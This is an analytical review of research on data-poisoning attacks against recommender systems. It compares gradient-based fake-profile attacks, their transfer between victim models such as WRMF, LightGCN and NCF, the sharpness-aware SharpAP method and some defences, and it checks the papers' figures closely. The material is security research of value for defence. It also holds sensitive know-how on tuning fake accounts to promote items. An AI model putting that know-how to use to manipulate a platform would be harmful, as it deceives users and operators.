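One of Tang and colleagues' two complaints about earlier optimised attacks was that researchers tested them on the same model they had tuned them on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. They assumed that the attacker knows the platform's algorithm and its parameters, and defended this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. That assumption makes sense for an operator who wants to know how bad an attack could get, but testing an attack only on the model it was tuned on can't show how much less effective it would be if the attacker guessed the algorithm wrong.

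Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, ran one test in which the attacker saw only part of the ratings and did not know the length of the platform's vectors. Each vector had 64 numbers, and guessing a different length made little difference. But the attacker still knew that the platform used matrix factorisation, and the paper never tested the main attack on another type of model.

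The complaint is a little too broad, since Fang and colleagues (2018) and Chen and colleagues (2019) had already tried their profiles on other types of model.

### The part of the gradient that earlier attacks left out

The other complaint concerns the gradient, which gives the attacker a direction of change for every fake entry. Tang and colleagues write it in full as

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

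where $\hat X$ is the block of fake rows, $\theta^*$ the surrogate's parameters after training on real and fake data together, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's loss. The term before the plus sign is the direct effect: how the loss would change if a fake entry changed and the trained parameters stayed put. The term after it is the effect through training. It measures how training moves the parameters when the fake data change, and what that movement does to the loss. Tang and colleagues say that earlier attacks dropped the effect through training.

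In WRMF, fake clicks affect a real user's scores only through the trained parameters. The user's score for an item is $P_u^{\top}Q_i$, which contains no fake entry, so the direct effect is exactly zero. ItemAE, by contrast, takes an item's whole column of clicks as input, including those from fake accounts, so a fake click changes its output even before any retraining. The random-walk recommender of the previous section has no trained parameters, so the direct effect is the whole gradient.

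An attack on matrix factorisation that dropped the entire effect through training would have no gradient to follow. The earlier attacks kept a piece of it. Li and colleagues start from the conditions that the user and item vectors satisfy once training has finished, and ask how the vectors respond to a small change in one fake rating $\hat x_{fi}$, the rating that fake account $f$ gives to item $i$. In the notation used for WRMF, and with their separate penalties on user and item vectors written as a single $\lambda$, their answer is

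$$\frac{\partial P_u}{\partial \hat x_{fi}}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \hat x_{fi}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{v\in N_i}P_vP_v^{\top}\Big)^{-1}P_f$$

for every real user $u$, where $N_i$ contains everyone, real or fake, who rated item $i$. The item's vector moves, and the real users' vectors stay where they are. Li and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the real ratings do not change. That is true, but training fits each real user's vector to the item vectors as well as to the ratings. When the item vectors move, the user vectors follow. The 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues uses the same approximation.

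The omission matters most for filler items, the other items in a fake profile. Suppose a fake account clicks the target and then a café. Training fits the account's vector $P_f$ to all its clicks, so $P_f$ shifts towards the café. The target's vector depends on the vectors of those who clicked it, so it shifts too, which changes every real user's score for the target. The real users' vectors then adjust, and the changes keep spreading until training settles. The partial formulas leave out this chain because they only describe how an item's vector responds to a rating of that same item. If the attacker only wants to raise the target's predicted ratings, the derivative with respect to every other rating in the profile is therefore zero. Fang and colleagues compare the target with the items already on users' lists, so their gradient does respond to ratings of those rivals. But it only reflects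 how the rivals compete with the target, and leaves out how rating them could link the target to the people who like them.

Some of their results suggest that choosing filler items carefully helps most when an attacker has few fake accounts. They compared their attack with a version of Li and colleagues' attack that picks filler items at random. On Amazon music data, with fake accounts at 3 per cent of real users, the random version put the target in the top ten for 36.8 per cent of users and their own attack did so for 41.7 per cent. With fake accounts at 0.3 per cent, the figures were 1.1 and 5.4 per cent. The two attacks also have different loss functions, so filler items may not account for the whole gap.

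To get the complete gradient, Tang and colleagues differentiate through the training process itself, a technique called unrolling. If training takes small steps of size $\eta$ down the gradient of the training loss, then

$$\theta^{(m+1)}=\theta^{(m)}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(\theta^{(m)},\hat X\big)$$

and each step passes on the influence of the fake data according to

$$\frac{d\theta^{(m+1)}}{d\hat X}=\big(I-\eta\,\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big)\frac{d\theta^{(m)}}{d\hat X}-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\hat X}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

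The first part of the right-hand side carries forward the changes from earlier steps, and the rest adds the fake data's effect on the current step. After the last step, the result is the missing factor $\partial\theta^*/\partial\hat X$. Software gets the same answer with less computation by working backwards from the attack loss, but it has to store the parameters from every step. With 128 numbers per vector, a WRMF model of the Gowalla data has about 3.5 million parameters. The attacker must repeat the whole calculation each time the fake profiles change.

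Tang and colleagues therefore also consider approximations. An attacker can unroll only the last few training steps, assuming they account for most of the influence, or use the direct effect alone. The second option requires a surrogate such as ItemAE, whose scores depend directly on the fake entries.

### What happened to the six victims

The Gowalla check-in data covered 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. The attacker added fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the real users and promoted five target venues at once. Tang and colleagues measured HR@50 over four runs. The table shows the results for popular targets under WRMF+SGD, an attack tuned on WRMF that computes the gradient by unrolling. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model in many small steps.

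| Victim | Clean | Poisoned | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as surrogate) | 10.14% | 14.05% | 3.91 | 39% |
| ItemAE | 10.43% | 12.68% | 2.25 | 22% |
| NCF | 11.77% | 12.54% | 0.77 | 7% |
| Mult-VAE | 9.57% | 16.82% | 7.25 | 76% |
| CML | 11.59% | 15.95% | 4.36 | 38% |
| ItemCF | 14.98% | 25.54% | 10.56 | 70% |

ItemCF, which counts how many users two items share, gained 2.7 times as much as WRMF, and Mult-VAE gained nearly twice as much. CML gained slightly more than WRMF in percentage points and slightly less in relative terms, so the two are best treated as equal. ItemAE gained less, and NCF gained only 0.77 points, or about 100 extra users out of 13,100, compared with nearly 1,400 for ItemCF. Four runs are not many for judging a difference as small as NCF's.

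These gains have no obvious relation to how closely a victim resembles the surrogate. NCF gained least, although it is in one sense the closest of the other five to WRMF, since ordinary matrix factorisation is a special case of it. The largest gain was for ItemCF, which has no vectors or training loss. The clean hit ratios don't predict the gains either. Before the attack, ItemCF showed the targets to the most users and Mult-VAE to the fewest, yet those two gained more than the rest.

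The way ItemCF measures similarity may explain much of its gain. Suppose 200 people visited a target and 100 visited another venue, including 20 who visited both. The similarity is then 20 divided by 280, or about 0.07. If 50 fake accounts include both venues, it becomes 70 divided by 330, or about 0.21. Those 50 accounts, well under half of the attacker's budget, triple the similarity, and the target now ranks higher for everyone who visited the other venue. An attacker who tuned on WRMF could benefit from this effect without aiming for it, because any tuning that puts the target in the same profiles as popular venues will raise the number of visitors they share.

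The small gain on NCF is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' neighbour-based attack raised the hit ratio on an NCF system by 32 points on Amazon data, so attacks designed for other algorithms can work on NCF. But that data was much sparser, the attacker had proportionally twice as many accounts, and the target was a single item. On Gowalla, the profiles may have suited NCF badly, or NCF may have been hard to poison with any profiles. The experiment didn't include an attack tuned to NCF, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

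### Larger gains elsewhere and a loss from mismatch

Tang and colleagues also found that WRMF and ItemAE were each damaged most by the attack tuned on their own type of model, although in the table, poison tuned on WRMF did more damage to three other models than to WRMF.

The table's results and the finding about matched attacks can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. The table follows one set of profiles across victims, so the 10.56 points on ItemCF partly reflect how easy ItemCF is to poison. The finding about matched attacks compares different profiles on the same victim. On ItemAE, profiles tuned on ItemAE gained more than the 2.25 points gained by profiles tuned on WRMF, while on WRMF the WRMF-tuned profiles did more than the ItemAE-tuned ones.

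The attacks lost some of their effect when they crossed from one surrogate's type to the other's, in both directions. The size of the loss is less clear, because Tang and colleagues plot the matched ItemAE result without printing its value. The share of effect kept on ItemAE is below 1 and equals 2.25 divided by that matched gain. WRMF's 3.91 can't replace the matched gain in this calculation, because dividing by it gives 58 per cent for ItemAE but an absurd 270 per cent for ItemCF.

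The size of the loss is unknown for the other four victims. A matched attack on Mult-VAE might have gained 8 points, in which case the WRMF-tuned profiles kept nearly all the available effect, or 30 points, in which case they kept less than a quarter. The 100 per cent limit on hit ratio, which helped in interpreting the large gain on Amazon data in 2018, is of little help here because it guarantees only that the profiles achieved 12 per cent of the best possible gain on ItemCF and 8 per cent on Mult-VAE.

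Tang and colleagues guess that ItemAE and Mult-VAE share some structure, which would help poison tuned on one work on the other. Both are autoencoders, although ItemAE compresses an item's column of clicks and Mult-VAE compresses a user's row. The guess is reasonable, but the results of the WRMF-tuned attack don't support it, since the same profiles gained more than three times as much on Mult-VAE as on ItemAE. The two models could still share a weakness that only an attack tuned on one of them would exploit. Testing for that would require tuning an attack on Mult-VAE too, then comparing how much of its effect on Mult-VAE the ItemAE-tuned and WRMF-tuned profiles each achieve.

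### The same surrogate trained in two ways

The experiment also included a second attack tuned on WRMF, called WRMF+ALS, whose poison transferred much worse than that of WRMF+SGD. The two surrogates have the same scoring rule and training loss, but WRMF+ALS trains its surrogate with alternating least squares. This method fixes the item vectors and calculates the best user vectors with an exact formula, then fixes the user vectors and calculates the best item vectors, and repeats. WRMF+ALS also uses a partial gradient of the kind that Li and colleagues introduced, while WRMF+SGD differentiates through training.

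"WRMF" is therefore an incomplete description of the attacker's surrogate. Two attackers could make the same guess about the platform's algorithm, yet one could do far more damage to the same victims because they differ in how they process their data, train their surrogates and use the trained models.

The solver and the gradient changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible, though either is plausible. WRMF's training loss has many local minima, and ALS and SGD may converge to different ones, so profiles tuned against the ALS solution could depend on features of it that other models lack. The partial gradient leaves out most of the influence of filler items, so an attacker who follows it may never find a good set of fillers.

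If the attacker's gradient is poor, the poison should be weak on every victim, including WRMF, but it could keep as large a share of its effect on other victims as a stronger attack would. If the attacker fits the profiles too closely to one solver's solution, the poison should work well when the victim uses that solver and badly when it uses another, which is a failure of transfer. Two more attacks would separate these causes. One would train WRMF by ALS and differentiate through all its steps, which is possible because each step is an ordinary formula. The other would train WRMF by SGD and use the partial gradient. If the complete gradient improved the poison under both solvers, the gradient would be the cause. If SGD improved it under both gradients, the solver would be the cause.

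### Rarely clicked targets

The table covers only popular venues. Tang and colleagues repeated the test at four levels of popularity on all six victims, and the attack was less effective for rarely clicked targets. That makes it less useful to those with the most reason to try it, such as new businesses with few visitors, because popular venues already appear on some users' lists without an attack.

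The hit ratio explains some of this, because it rises only when a target enters a user's top 50. A popular venue probably ranks just outside the top 50 for many users, so a small boost brings it in. A rarely clicked venue may start thousands of places down, so an attack can raise it a long way without producing a hit.

The attacker's loss function does little to correct for this. For each user, the loss is $-\log p_{uk}$, where $p_{uk}$ is the target's share of that user's total score after the exponential transformation. Its slope with respect to the target's score is $-(1-p_{uk})$. WRMF fits its scores to 0s and 1s, so most of them stay close to that range, and with 14,000 venues no venue's share is much above 0.02%. The slope is therefore almost exactly $-1$ for every user. This means the loss gives almost the same weight to raising the target's score for a user who has it ranked 51st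 as for one who has it ranked 10,000th, although only the first is close to becoming a hit.

In *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Li, Di and Chen (2022) make a similar criticism of existing attacks in general, saying that they concentrate on "difficult" users, who have little inclination towards the target item. When the target is rarely clicked, nearly all users are difficult in this sense, and an attacker who treats everyone alike will direct most of the effort at people the attack can't influence.

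One could also expect the opposite, because fake accounts can easily move the vector of an item that has few real users. Whether such an item is easier or harder to promote depends on whether the ease of moving its vector outweighs the distance it has to move. Other experiments gave mixed results. In 2018, Fang and colleagues attacked their graph recommender using two kinds of target, items chosen at random and items with at most five ratings. These are the gains in top-ten hit ratio, in percentage points.

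| Data | Fake accounts | Random targets | Unpopular targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 1% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| MovieLens | 3% | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| MovieLens | 5% | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Amazon video | 1% | 6.06 | 5.75 |
| Amazon video | 3% | 18.09 | 17.26 |
| Amazon video | 5% | 29.47 | 28.44 |

Unpopular targets gained slightly less in percentage points in every row, but Fang and colleagues describe the effect as larger for them because they compare multiples. With 3 per cent fake accounts on the Amazon data, the hit ratio rose about 1,700-fold for an unpopular target and 96-fold for a random one. The multiples differ because the unpopular targets started at 0.01 per cent and the random ones at 0.19 per cent. The Amazon comparison is a weak test of popularity, since the average item there had fewer than five ratings and a random target was usually unpopular too.

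On MovieLens, with 3 per cent fake accounts, untuned profiles with randomly chosen filler items gave random targets a small gain of 0.16 points and unpopular targets no gain. Tuned profiles gave both kinds of target a gain of about a point. The whole gain for unpopular films therefore came from tuning, so an attacker who tuned on the wrong model could not have relied on the number of fake accounts alone to produce a gain.

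Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they attacked NeuMF on MovieLens. With 5 per cent fake accounts, their attack gained 2.06 points for unpopular films and 1.26 for random ones. It was a matched attack on a neural network, with five times the proportion of fake accounts that Tang and colleagues allowed and a top ten instead of a top 50. Any of these differences could account for the reversal. The disadvantage of rarely clicked targets on Gowalla therefore applies to that attack, budget and dataset, and is not a general rule about poisoning.

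## The 2026 test of overfitting to the surrogate

The 2020 experiment did not establish how much effect attacks lose in transfer, but results that Xie and colleagues published in 2026 allow an estimate. They tuned five attacks on WRMF and again on LightGCN, then trained both models on each set of poisoned data. In the ten resulting comparisons, the attacks kept between 64 and 96 per cent of their effect when moved to the other model, with an average of about 80 per cent.

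The 2026 paper argues that fake profiles overfit the surrogate, meaning that tuning exploits peculiarities that other models don't share. Its evidence comes from a different comparison, which tests one set of profiles on several victim models. The profiles were made with RevAdv, the paper's name for the 2020 attack that differentiates through WRMF's training. On the MovieLens-1M film ratings, RevAdv raised HR@10 by 32 per cent of its clean value on WRMF, but by only 22 per cent on LightGCN, 18 per cent on SGL and 16 per cent on BPR.

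### One set of profiles on five victims

Xie and colleagues count only five-star ratings on MovieLens-1M as clicks, which leaves 6,014 users and 3,232 films. The attacker adds about 60 fake accounts with up to 38 films each and promotes five targets at once. At this scale, the percentages represent few people. On BPR, the attack raised HR@10 by 16 per cent, to 1.25 per cent, which is about ten extra users.

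Most of their other results use HR@20 and cover two more datasets, Gowalla and Amazon-book (52,643 users and 91,599 books). The table shows RevAdv's gain over the clean model in percentage points, with the gain relative to the clean hit ratio in brackets. WRMF was the surrogate throughout.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M | Gowalla | Amazon-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 1.29 (21%) | 0.16 (13%) | 0.0205 (13%) |
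| BPR | 0.39 (13%) | 0.15 (10%) | 0.0090 (8%) |
| LightGCN | 0.74 (18%) | 0.66 (67%) | 0.0125 (8%) |
| SGL | 0.25 (15%) | 0.64 (66%) | 0.0108 (5%) |
| SimGCL | 0.51 (34%) | 0.34 (31%) | 0.0521 (32%) |

On MovieLens, the four models in the opening example kept roughly the same order, although the gap between WRMF and the rest narrowed. On Gowalla the order reversed, and LightGCN and SGL each gained about four times as many points as WRMF, the model the attacker had used to tune the profiles. On Amazon-book, WRMF was ahead of three victims but well behind SimGCL. WRMF did not have the largest relative gain on any of the three datasets.

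The choice of target can reverse the order on MovieLens too. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues drew the five targets from the most popular fifth of films. RevAdv then gained 2.93 points on SGL, 2.36 on WRMF, 2.14 on LightGCN and 0.84 on BPR. With targets from the other four-fifths, it gained 0.32 points on both SGL and LightGCN, 0.23 on WRMF and 0.12 on BPR. BPR was the only algorithm on which RevAdv gained less than on WRMF in both tests.

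On Gowalla, Xie and colleagues also tested untuned profiles, which contained the targets, some popular items and many random ones. These gained 0.33 points on LightGCN, half as much as RevAdv, but only 0.04 on WRMF. LightGCN was evidently easier to poison, whatever the attacker had tuned on, which helps to explain the results here. It doesn't explain the results on SGL, where the untuned profiles gained 0.11 points and RevAdv gained 0.64, so most of RevAdv's gain came from tuning on a model of a different type.

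If overfitting to WRMF were the main influence on these numbers, WRMF would usually show the largest gain. It often doesn't, but this is weak evidence against overfitting, because some victim models are easier to poison than others.

### The loss on a fixed victim

A fairer test compares two surrogates on the same victim, and Xie and colleagues ran one on MovieLens. Without an attack, 6.14 per cent of WRMF's users saw a target in their top 20. RevAdv raised this to 7.43 per cent when tuned on WRMF and to 7.03 per cent when tuned on LightGCN:

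$$\frac{7.03-6.14}{7.43-6.14}=\frac{0.89}{1.29}=69\%$$

On LightGCN, the clean hit ratio was 4.17 per cent. RevAdv raised it to 4.91 per cent when tuned on WRMF and to 5.32 per cent when tuned on LightGCN:

$$\frac{4.91-4.17}{5.32-4.17}=\frac{0.74}{1.15}=64\%$$

So the attacker lost about a third of the effect by tuning on the wrong model. The other four attacks have somewhat different goals. RAPU allows for incomplete data. DADA, proposed by Li, Di and Chen, focuses on easily influenced users and tries to reach a diverse set of them. CLeaR aims to spread the target's reach across users, and DDSP promotes both the target and items that users already like. The table gives each attack's gains in percentage points and the share of the effect it kept.

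| Attack | WRMF victim, tuned on WRMF | WRMF victim, tuned on LightGCN | Share kept | LightGCN victim, tuned on LightGCN | LightGCN victim, tuned on WRMF | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 1.29 | 0.89 | 69% | 1.15 | 0.74 | 64% |
| RAPU | 1.47 | 1.07 | 73% | 1.03 | 0.86 | 83% |
| DADA | 1.45 | 1.19 | 82% | 1.27 | 1.22 | 96% |
| CLeaR | 1.27 | 1.13 | 89% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 88% |
| DDSP | 1.57 | 1.28 | 82% | 1.21 | 0.95 | 79% |

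All ten shares are below 1, which supports the claim that mismatch weakens attacks. The reduction is modest, though. RevAdv, the attack in the opening example, lost the most on both victims, so that example exaggerates how much attacks generally lose. DADA kept nearly all of its effect when moved from WRMF to LightGCN. The absolute losses are also small, ranging from 0.05 to 0.41 percentage points, or about 3 to 25 users.

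Losses of this size are hard to tell from noise. With WRMF as the victim, Xie and colleagues report a hit ratio for RevAdv of 7.43 per cent plus or minus 0.4 for the matched attack and 7.03 plus or minus 0.2 for the mismatched one. Each figure is an average over ten runs. If the plus-or-minus values are standard deviations, the averages are about three times as precise as a single run, and four of the ten losses, those of RevAdv and RAPU on both victims, exceed twice the standard error of the difference. If the values are standard errors, none of the ten losses exceeds that threshold.

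The agreement in direction across the ten comparisons is stronger evidence than any single loss. If mismatch made no difference, ten independent comparisons would all fall on the same side about once in 500 tries. These ten share a dataset and two surrogates, so chance agreement is more likely than that. Some of the spread may come from the choice of target films rather than from mismatch, because each run drew new targets and popular films raise the hit ratio for matched and mismatched poison alike. Comparing the two attacks run by run on the same targets would remove that variation.

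The clean hit ratio adds more uncertainty because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For WRMF, its reported spread is half a point. RevAdv's share on WRMF would be 49 per cent if the true clean hit ratio were half a point higher than 6.14 per cent, and 78 per cent if it were half a point lower. On LightGCN, the spread is 0.7 points, almost as large as the whole gain from WRMF-tuned RevAdv. The individual shares are therefore rough estimates, and a difference such as that between 82 and 89 per cent means little.

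A more basic problem is that SimGCL's clean HR@20 on MovieLens differs between two tables. It is 1.52 per cent in the table for WRMF-tuned attacks and 2.42 per cent in the table for LightGCN-tuned ones. The figures should match because an unpoisoned model doesn't depend on the attacker's surrogate, and the clean figures for the other four victims do match. If the higher figure is the correct baseline, WRMF-tuned RevAdv reduced the targets' exposure on SimGCL, since its poisoned hit ratio was 2.03 per cent. The 34 per cent gain on SimGCL is therefore unreliable, as is any comparison of the two surrogates on that victim. The discrepancy doesn't affect the gains of about 30 per cent on Gowalla and Amazon-book, which come from other tables.

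### LightGCN-tuned poison on LightGCN's relatives

The same data cast doubt on one explanation for the loss. Xie and colleagues observe that poison tuned on LightGCN transfers less well to other victims than poison tuned on WRMF. They suggest that the LightGCN poison overfits patterns that LightGCN creates when it averages vectors over several steps of the click graph.

SGL is built on LightGCN, so poison that exploits LightGCN's averaging should do comparatively well on it. But all five attacks did worse on SGL when tuned on LightGCN than when tuned on WRMF. RevAdv, for example, gained 0.11 points when tuned on LightGCN and 0.25 when tuned on WRMF. The differences are no larger than the reported spread, so they don't show that WRMF is the better surrogate for SGL, but they are also no evidence that a surrogate from the victim's own family helps.

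LightGCN may be a harder model to tune on, because its gradient has to pass through the graph averaging as well as through training. If the search finds weaker profiles as a result, part of the loss on the WRMF victim comes from the poorer search rather than from the difference between the models. On the LightGCN victim, a poorer search would instead weaken the matched attack and make the share look higher than it should. The two shares for RevAdv are close to each other, so any such bias was probably not large for that attack, but the experiment can't rule it out.

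### Sharpness as a diagnosis

Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of effect to sharpness. An attack is sharp if it works at the surrogate's exact trained parameters but weakens when those parameters shift slightly. A flat attack works over a wider range of parameters, so it should be more likely to work on a victim whose training ends at different ones. The idea comes from *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which developed it for poisoning classifiers.

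In the earlier notation, where a lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ means a more effective attack, the sharpness within a radius $\epsilon$ is

$$S_\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\Delta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)$$

It measures how much the attack can weaken if the parameters move by at most $\epsilon$ in the worst direction. The proposed remedy, SharpAP, tunes the fake profiles against those worst-case parameters instead of $\theta^*$. It can be added to any gradient-based attack, and Xie and colleagues added it to all five.

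They support it with a bound on the attacker's loss at the victim's parameters, $\theta^v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v)\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|+\frac{C}{2}\epsilon^2$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the surrogate, the only quantity that ordinary attacks reduce. The second term is the radius times the length of the gradient, and it grows when the loss is steep around $\theta^*$. The third term accounts for curvature, with $C$ limiting how fast the gradient can change. SharpAP reduces the sum of the first two terms. The two-line proof approximates the loss linearly, adds the largest error that the curvature permits, and assumes that the victim lies in the worst direction.

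The bound holds only if the victim's parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and it weakens quickly as that distance grows. Suppose the gradient has length 2 and $C$ is 10. At a distance of 0.05, the attacker's loss can rise by at most about 0.11. At a distance of 10, the bound allows a rise of 520, which is too loose to be useful.

### Whether the victim's parameters lie nearby

Xie and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable. Recommenders that learn vectors from the same clicks, they argue, should end up in a fairly small region of the space of possible vectors. Matrix factorisation provides a simple counterexample, because its scores are inner products. If $O$ is any rotation, then

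$$(OP_u)^{\top}(OQ_i)=P_u^{\top}O^{\top}O\,Q_i=P_u^{\top}Q_i$$

Rotating all the vectors together leaves the scores unchanged. It also leaves the penalty on large numbers unchanged, because rotation preserves length, so every orientation gives the same training loss. Two models can therefore make exactly the same recommendations and still have parameters that are far apart.

Two models that give the same scores can be much farther apart than the radius. Xie and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 for the whole list of parameters. A WRMF model of their MovieLens data has 9,246 vectors for real users and films, so a shift of that size moves a typical vector by about 0.0005. Reversing the sign of every number in the model changes no score, but even if each vector is only 0.1 long, the reversed copy is about 19 away from the original. The attack works equally well on both copies, yet the bound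 for a radius of 0.05 doesn't cover the reversed one.

The argument would hold under the weaker assumption that the victim is close to some rotated copy of the surrogate, because rotation changes neither the scores nor the attacker's loss. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) describes a similar adjustment to an industrial recommender in production. Retraining changes the meaning of each position in the recommender's vectors, and transforming successive versions to a fixed reference makes them comparable.

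Retraining changes more than the orientation, however. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained each of three matrix-factorisation models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours between runs, which rotation can't affect. They measured overlap as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. On MovieLens-1M, the overlap for films was 0.70 for BPR and 0.55 for a model called P-MF, where 0.55 means that the lists share about seven of their ten films.

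The recommendations also changed. On MovieLens-1M, the overlap between users' top-ten lists from two runs of the same model was 0.78 for BPR and 0.60 for the other two models. On BookCrossing, a much sparser set of book ratings, it was between 0.05 and 0.28, meaning the two runs shared from one to four or five of the ten books. A shift of 0.0005 per vector could hardly cause changes that large. If two copies of the same model differ this much when trained on the same clicks, the closeness assumption is implausible for two different models, even after the best possible rotation.

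Gabbolini and colleagues also found that rarely clicked items have the least stable vectors. Training adjusts these vectors less often, so they stay closer to their random starting values. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why unpopular targets are harder to promote. Such a target's vector varies more from run to run and starts out further from the real users' vectors.

The distance is undefined for some victims. The five victims in the 2026 study all represent each user and item as a single vector and score pairs by inner product, so an analyst can at least subtract one model's vectors from another's. ItemCF, NCF and Mult-VAE don't have parameters that match WRMF's one for one, so the bound doesn't apply to attacks on them, although the 2020 attack worked on all three to some extent.

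He and colleagues were more cautious about their original method. They note that it searches for a worse model of the same architecture and "does not explicitly consider the uncertainty of different architectures". They still report, as an empirical finding, better results when the architecture changes.

Xie and colleagues also plot the attacker's loss as they move the surrogate's parameters in two random directions, and they find a smoother surface with SharpAP than without it. But as they describe the procedure, the nearest plotted point lies more than a thousand times further from the trained parameters than 0.05, unless they shortened the random directions first. The plot may show that the attack tolerates large random changes, but it can't show how steep the loss is within the radius that appears in the bound.

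### What SharpAP gained

SharpAP improved the results despite the weak theory. The table shows the effect of adding it to WRMF-tuned RevAdv, in percentage points of HR@20. The brackets give the gain as a percentage of the clean hit ratio in one column and of RevAdv's hit ratio in the other.

| Data | Victim | Gain over the clean model | Gain over RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | WRMF | 1.69 (28%) | 0.40 (5%) |
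| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 1.40 (48%) | 1.01 (30%) |
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 2.25 (54%) | 1.51 (31%) |
| MovieLens-1M | SGL | 0.58 (34%) | 0.33 (17%) |
| MovieLens-1M | SimGCL | 0.82 (54%) | 0.31 (15%) |
| Gowalla | WRMF | 0.23 (19%) | 0.07 (5%) |
| Gowalla | BPR | 0.44 (30%) | 0.29 (18%) |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 1.14 (115%) | 0.48 (29%) |
| Gowalla | SGL | 0.96 (99%) | 0.32 (20%) |
| Gowalla | SimGCL | 0.52 (47%) | 0.18 (13%) |

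On Amazon-book, SharpAP raised RevAdv's hit ratios by 6 to 12 per cent. The improvements on BPR and LightGCN in the MovieLens test are several times the reported spread, so they are better supported than the transfer losses that SharpAP was meant to fix.

How large the improvement sounds depends heavily on the baseline. Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP, with RevAdv as the base, boosts HR@20 by 48 per cent on BPR and 27 per cent on WRMF. Those gains are over the clean model, so they include what RevAdv achieves alone. SharpAP itself contributed 30 per cent on BPR and 5 per cent on WRMF.

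The same paper does compare SharpAP with RevAdv for attacks aimed at one group of users. The attacker tries to get the target items recommended to women but not to men, and the paper measures success as the difference between the two groups' hit ratios. Xie and colleagues report improvements of 30 per cent for popular targets and 600 per cent for unpopular ones on WRMF. The 600 per cent improvement is a rise from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points.

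Three defences reduced SharpAP's effect but did not remove it. One deletes suspicious accounts, another adds its own fake users to make the model more robust, and the third perturbs the model during training by an amount that depends on the user. On BPR, SharpAP's HR@10 fell from 1.81 per cent to between 1.46 and 1.62 per cent, still above the 1.25 per cent that plain RevAdv reached with no defence.

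SharpAP also shows how much stronger the earlier attacks could have been. Nobody tuned an attack on BPR, so the share of effect kept there is unknown. But SharpAP gained 1.40 points on BPR with the same number of fake accounts, so RevAdv's gain of 0.39 was at most 28 per cent of what was possible. On LightGCN, SharpAP tuned on WRMF gained nearly twice as much as plain RevAdv tuned on LightGCN itself. The matched attacks behind the 64 to 96 per cent shares were far from the best available, so an attack can keep most of its matched effect and still fall well short of what an attacker could achieve.

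Better transfer may not fully explain the improvement. SharpAP also raised the hit ratio of every matched attack, by 0.32 to 0.47 points on WRMF and by 0.38 to 1.18 points on LightGCN. If the profiles had overfitted only to the surrogate's type, removing the overfitting should not help against a victim of the same type. One explanation is that the profiles overfit a single trained copy of the surrogate. A matched victim starts from different random values and ends with different parameters, so an attack that tolerates such changes will do better on it too. That would fit the instability Gabbolini and colleagues measured. Alternatively, SharpAP might just help the search find better profiles.

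With SharpAP, WRMF-tuned attacks on the LightGCN victim gained 113 to 120 per cent as much as LightGCN-tuned ones across all five cases. On the WRMF victim, LightGCN-tuned attacks gained 82 to 100 per cent as much as WRMF-tuned ones, compared with 69 to 89 per cent without SharpAP. WRMF was therefore as good as or better than LightGCN as a surrogate for both victims, which a simple account of structural mismatch doesn't predict. This fits the suspicion that LightGCN is hard to tune on.

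The share of exactly 100 per cent, for RevAdv with SharpAP, needs checking. The printed results on WRMF are the same whether the attacker tuned on WRMF or on LightGCN (7.83 per cent for HR@20 and 0.0087 for NDCG@20), and so are the results on BPR (4.34 per cent and 0.0051). Two different surrogates should produce different profiles, so four matching averages are an unlikely coincidence. A transcription error seems possible, although the reported spreads differ between the tables, so the rows are not complete copies. The other four attacks have no such matches in their SharpAP results. Without the doubtful entry, the shares on WRMF range from 82 to 92 per cent.

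### The earlier warning

Xie and colleagues claim to be the first to notice that poisoned data overfits the surrogate, but Tang and colleagues warned of the underlying problem in 2020 and tested for it on WRMF and ItemAE. They also proposed tuning on several different surrogates at once as a remedy, and noted that researchers had hardly explored this for recommenders. The 2026 study adds a diagnosis in terms of sharpness, a method based on that diagnosis, and a much larger set of comparisons.

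The 2020 results for less popular venues show the pattern that the 2026 paper opens with. When the targets were popular, poison tuned to WRMF had done more damage to three other models than to WRMF itself. But for venues in the less-clicked half, it gained 1.78 percentage points on WRMF and between 0.89 and 1.57 on the other five victims. It also gained most on WRMF for venues between the median and the 75th percentile. NCF, which had seemed almost immune when the targets were popular, had the second-largest gain in both groups.

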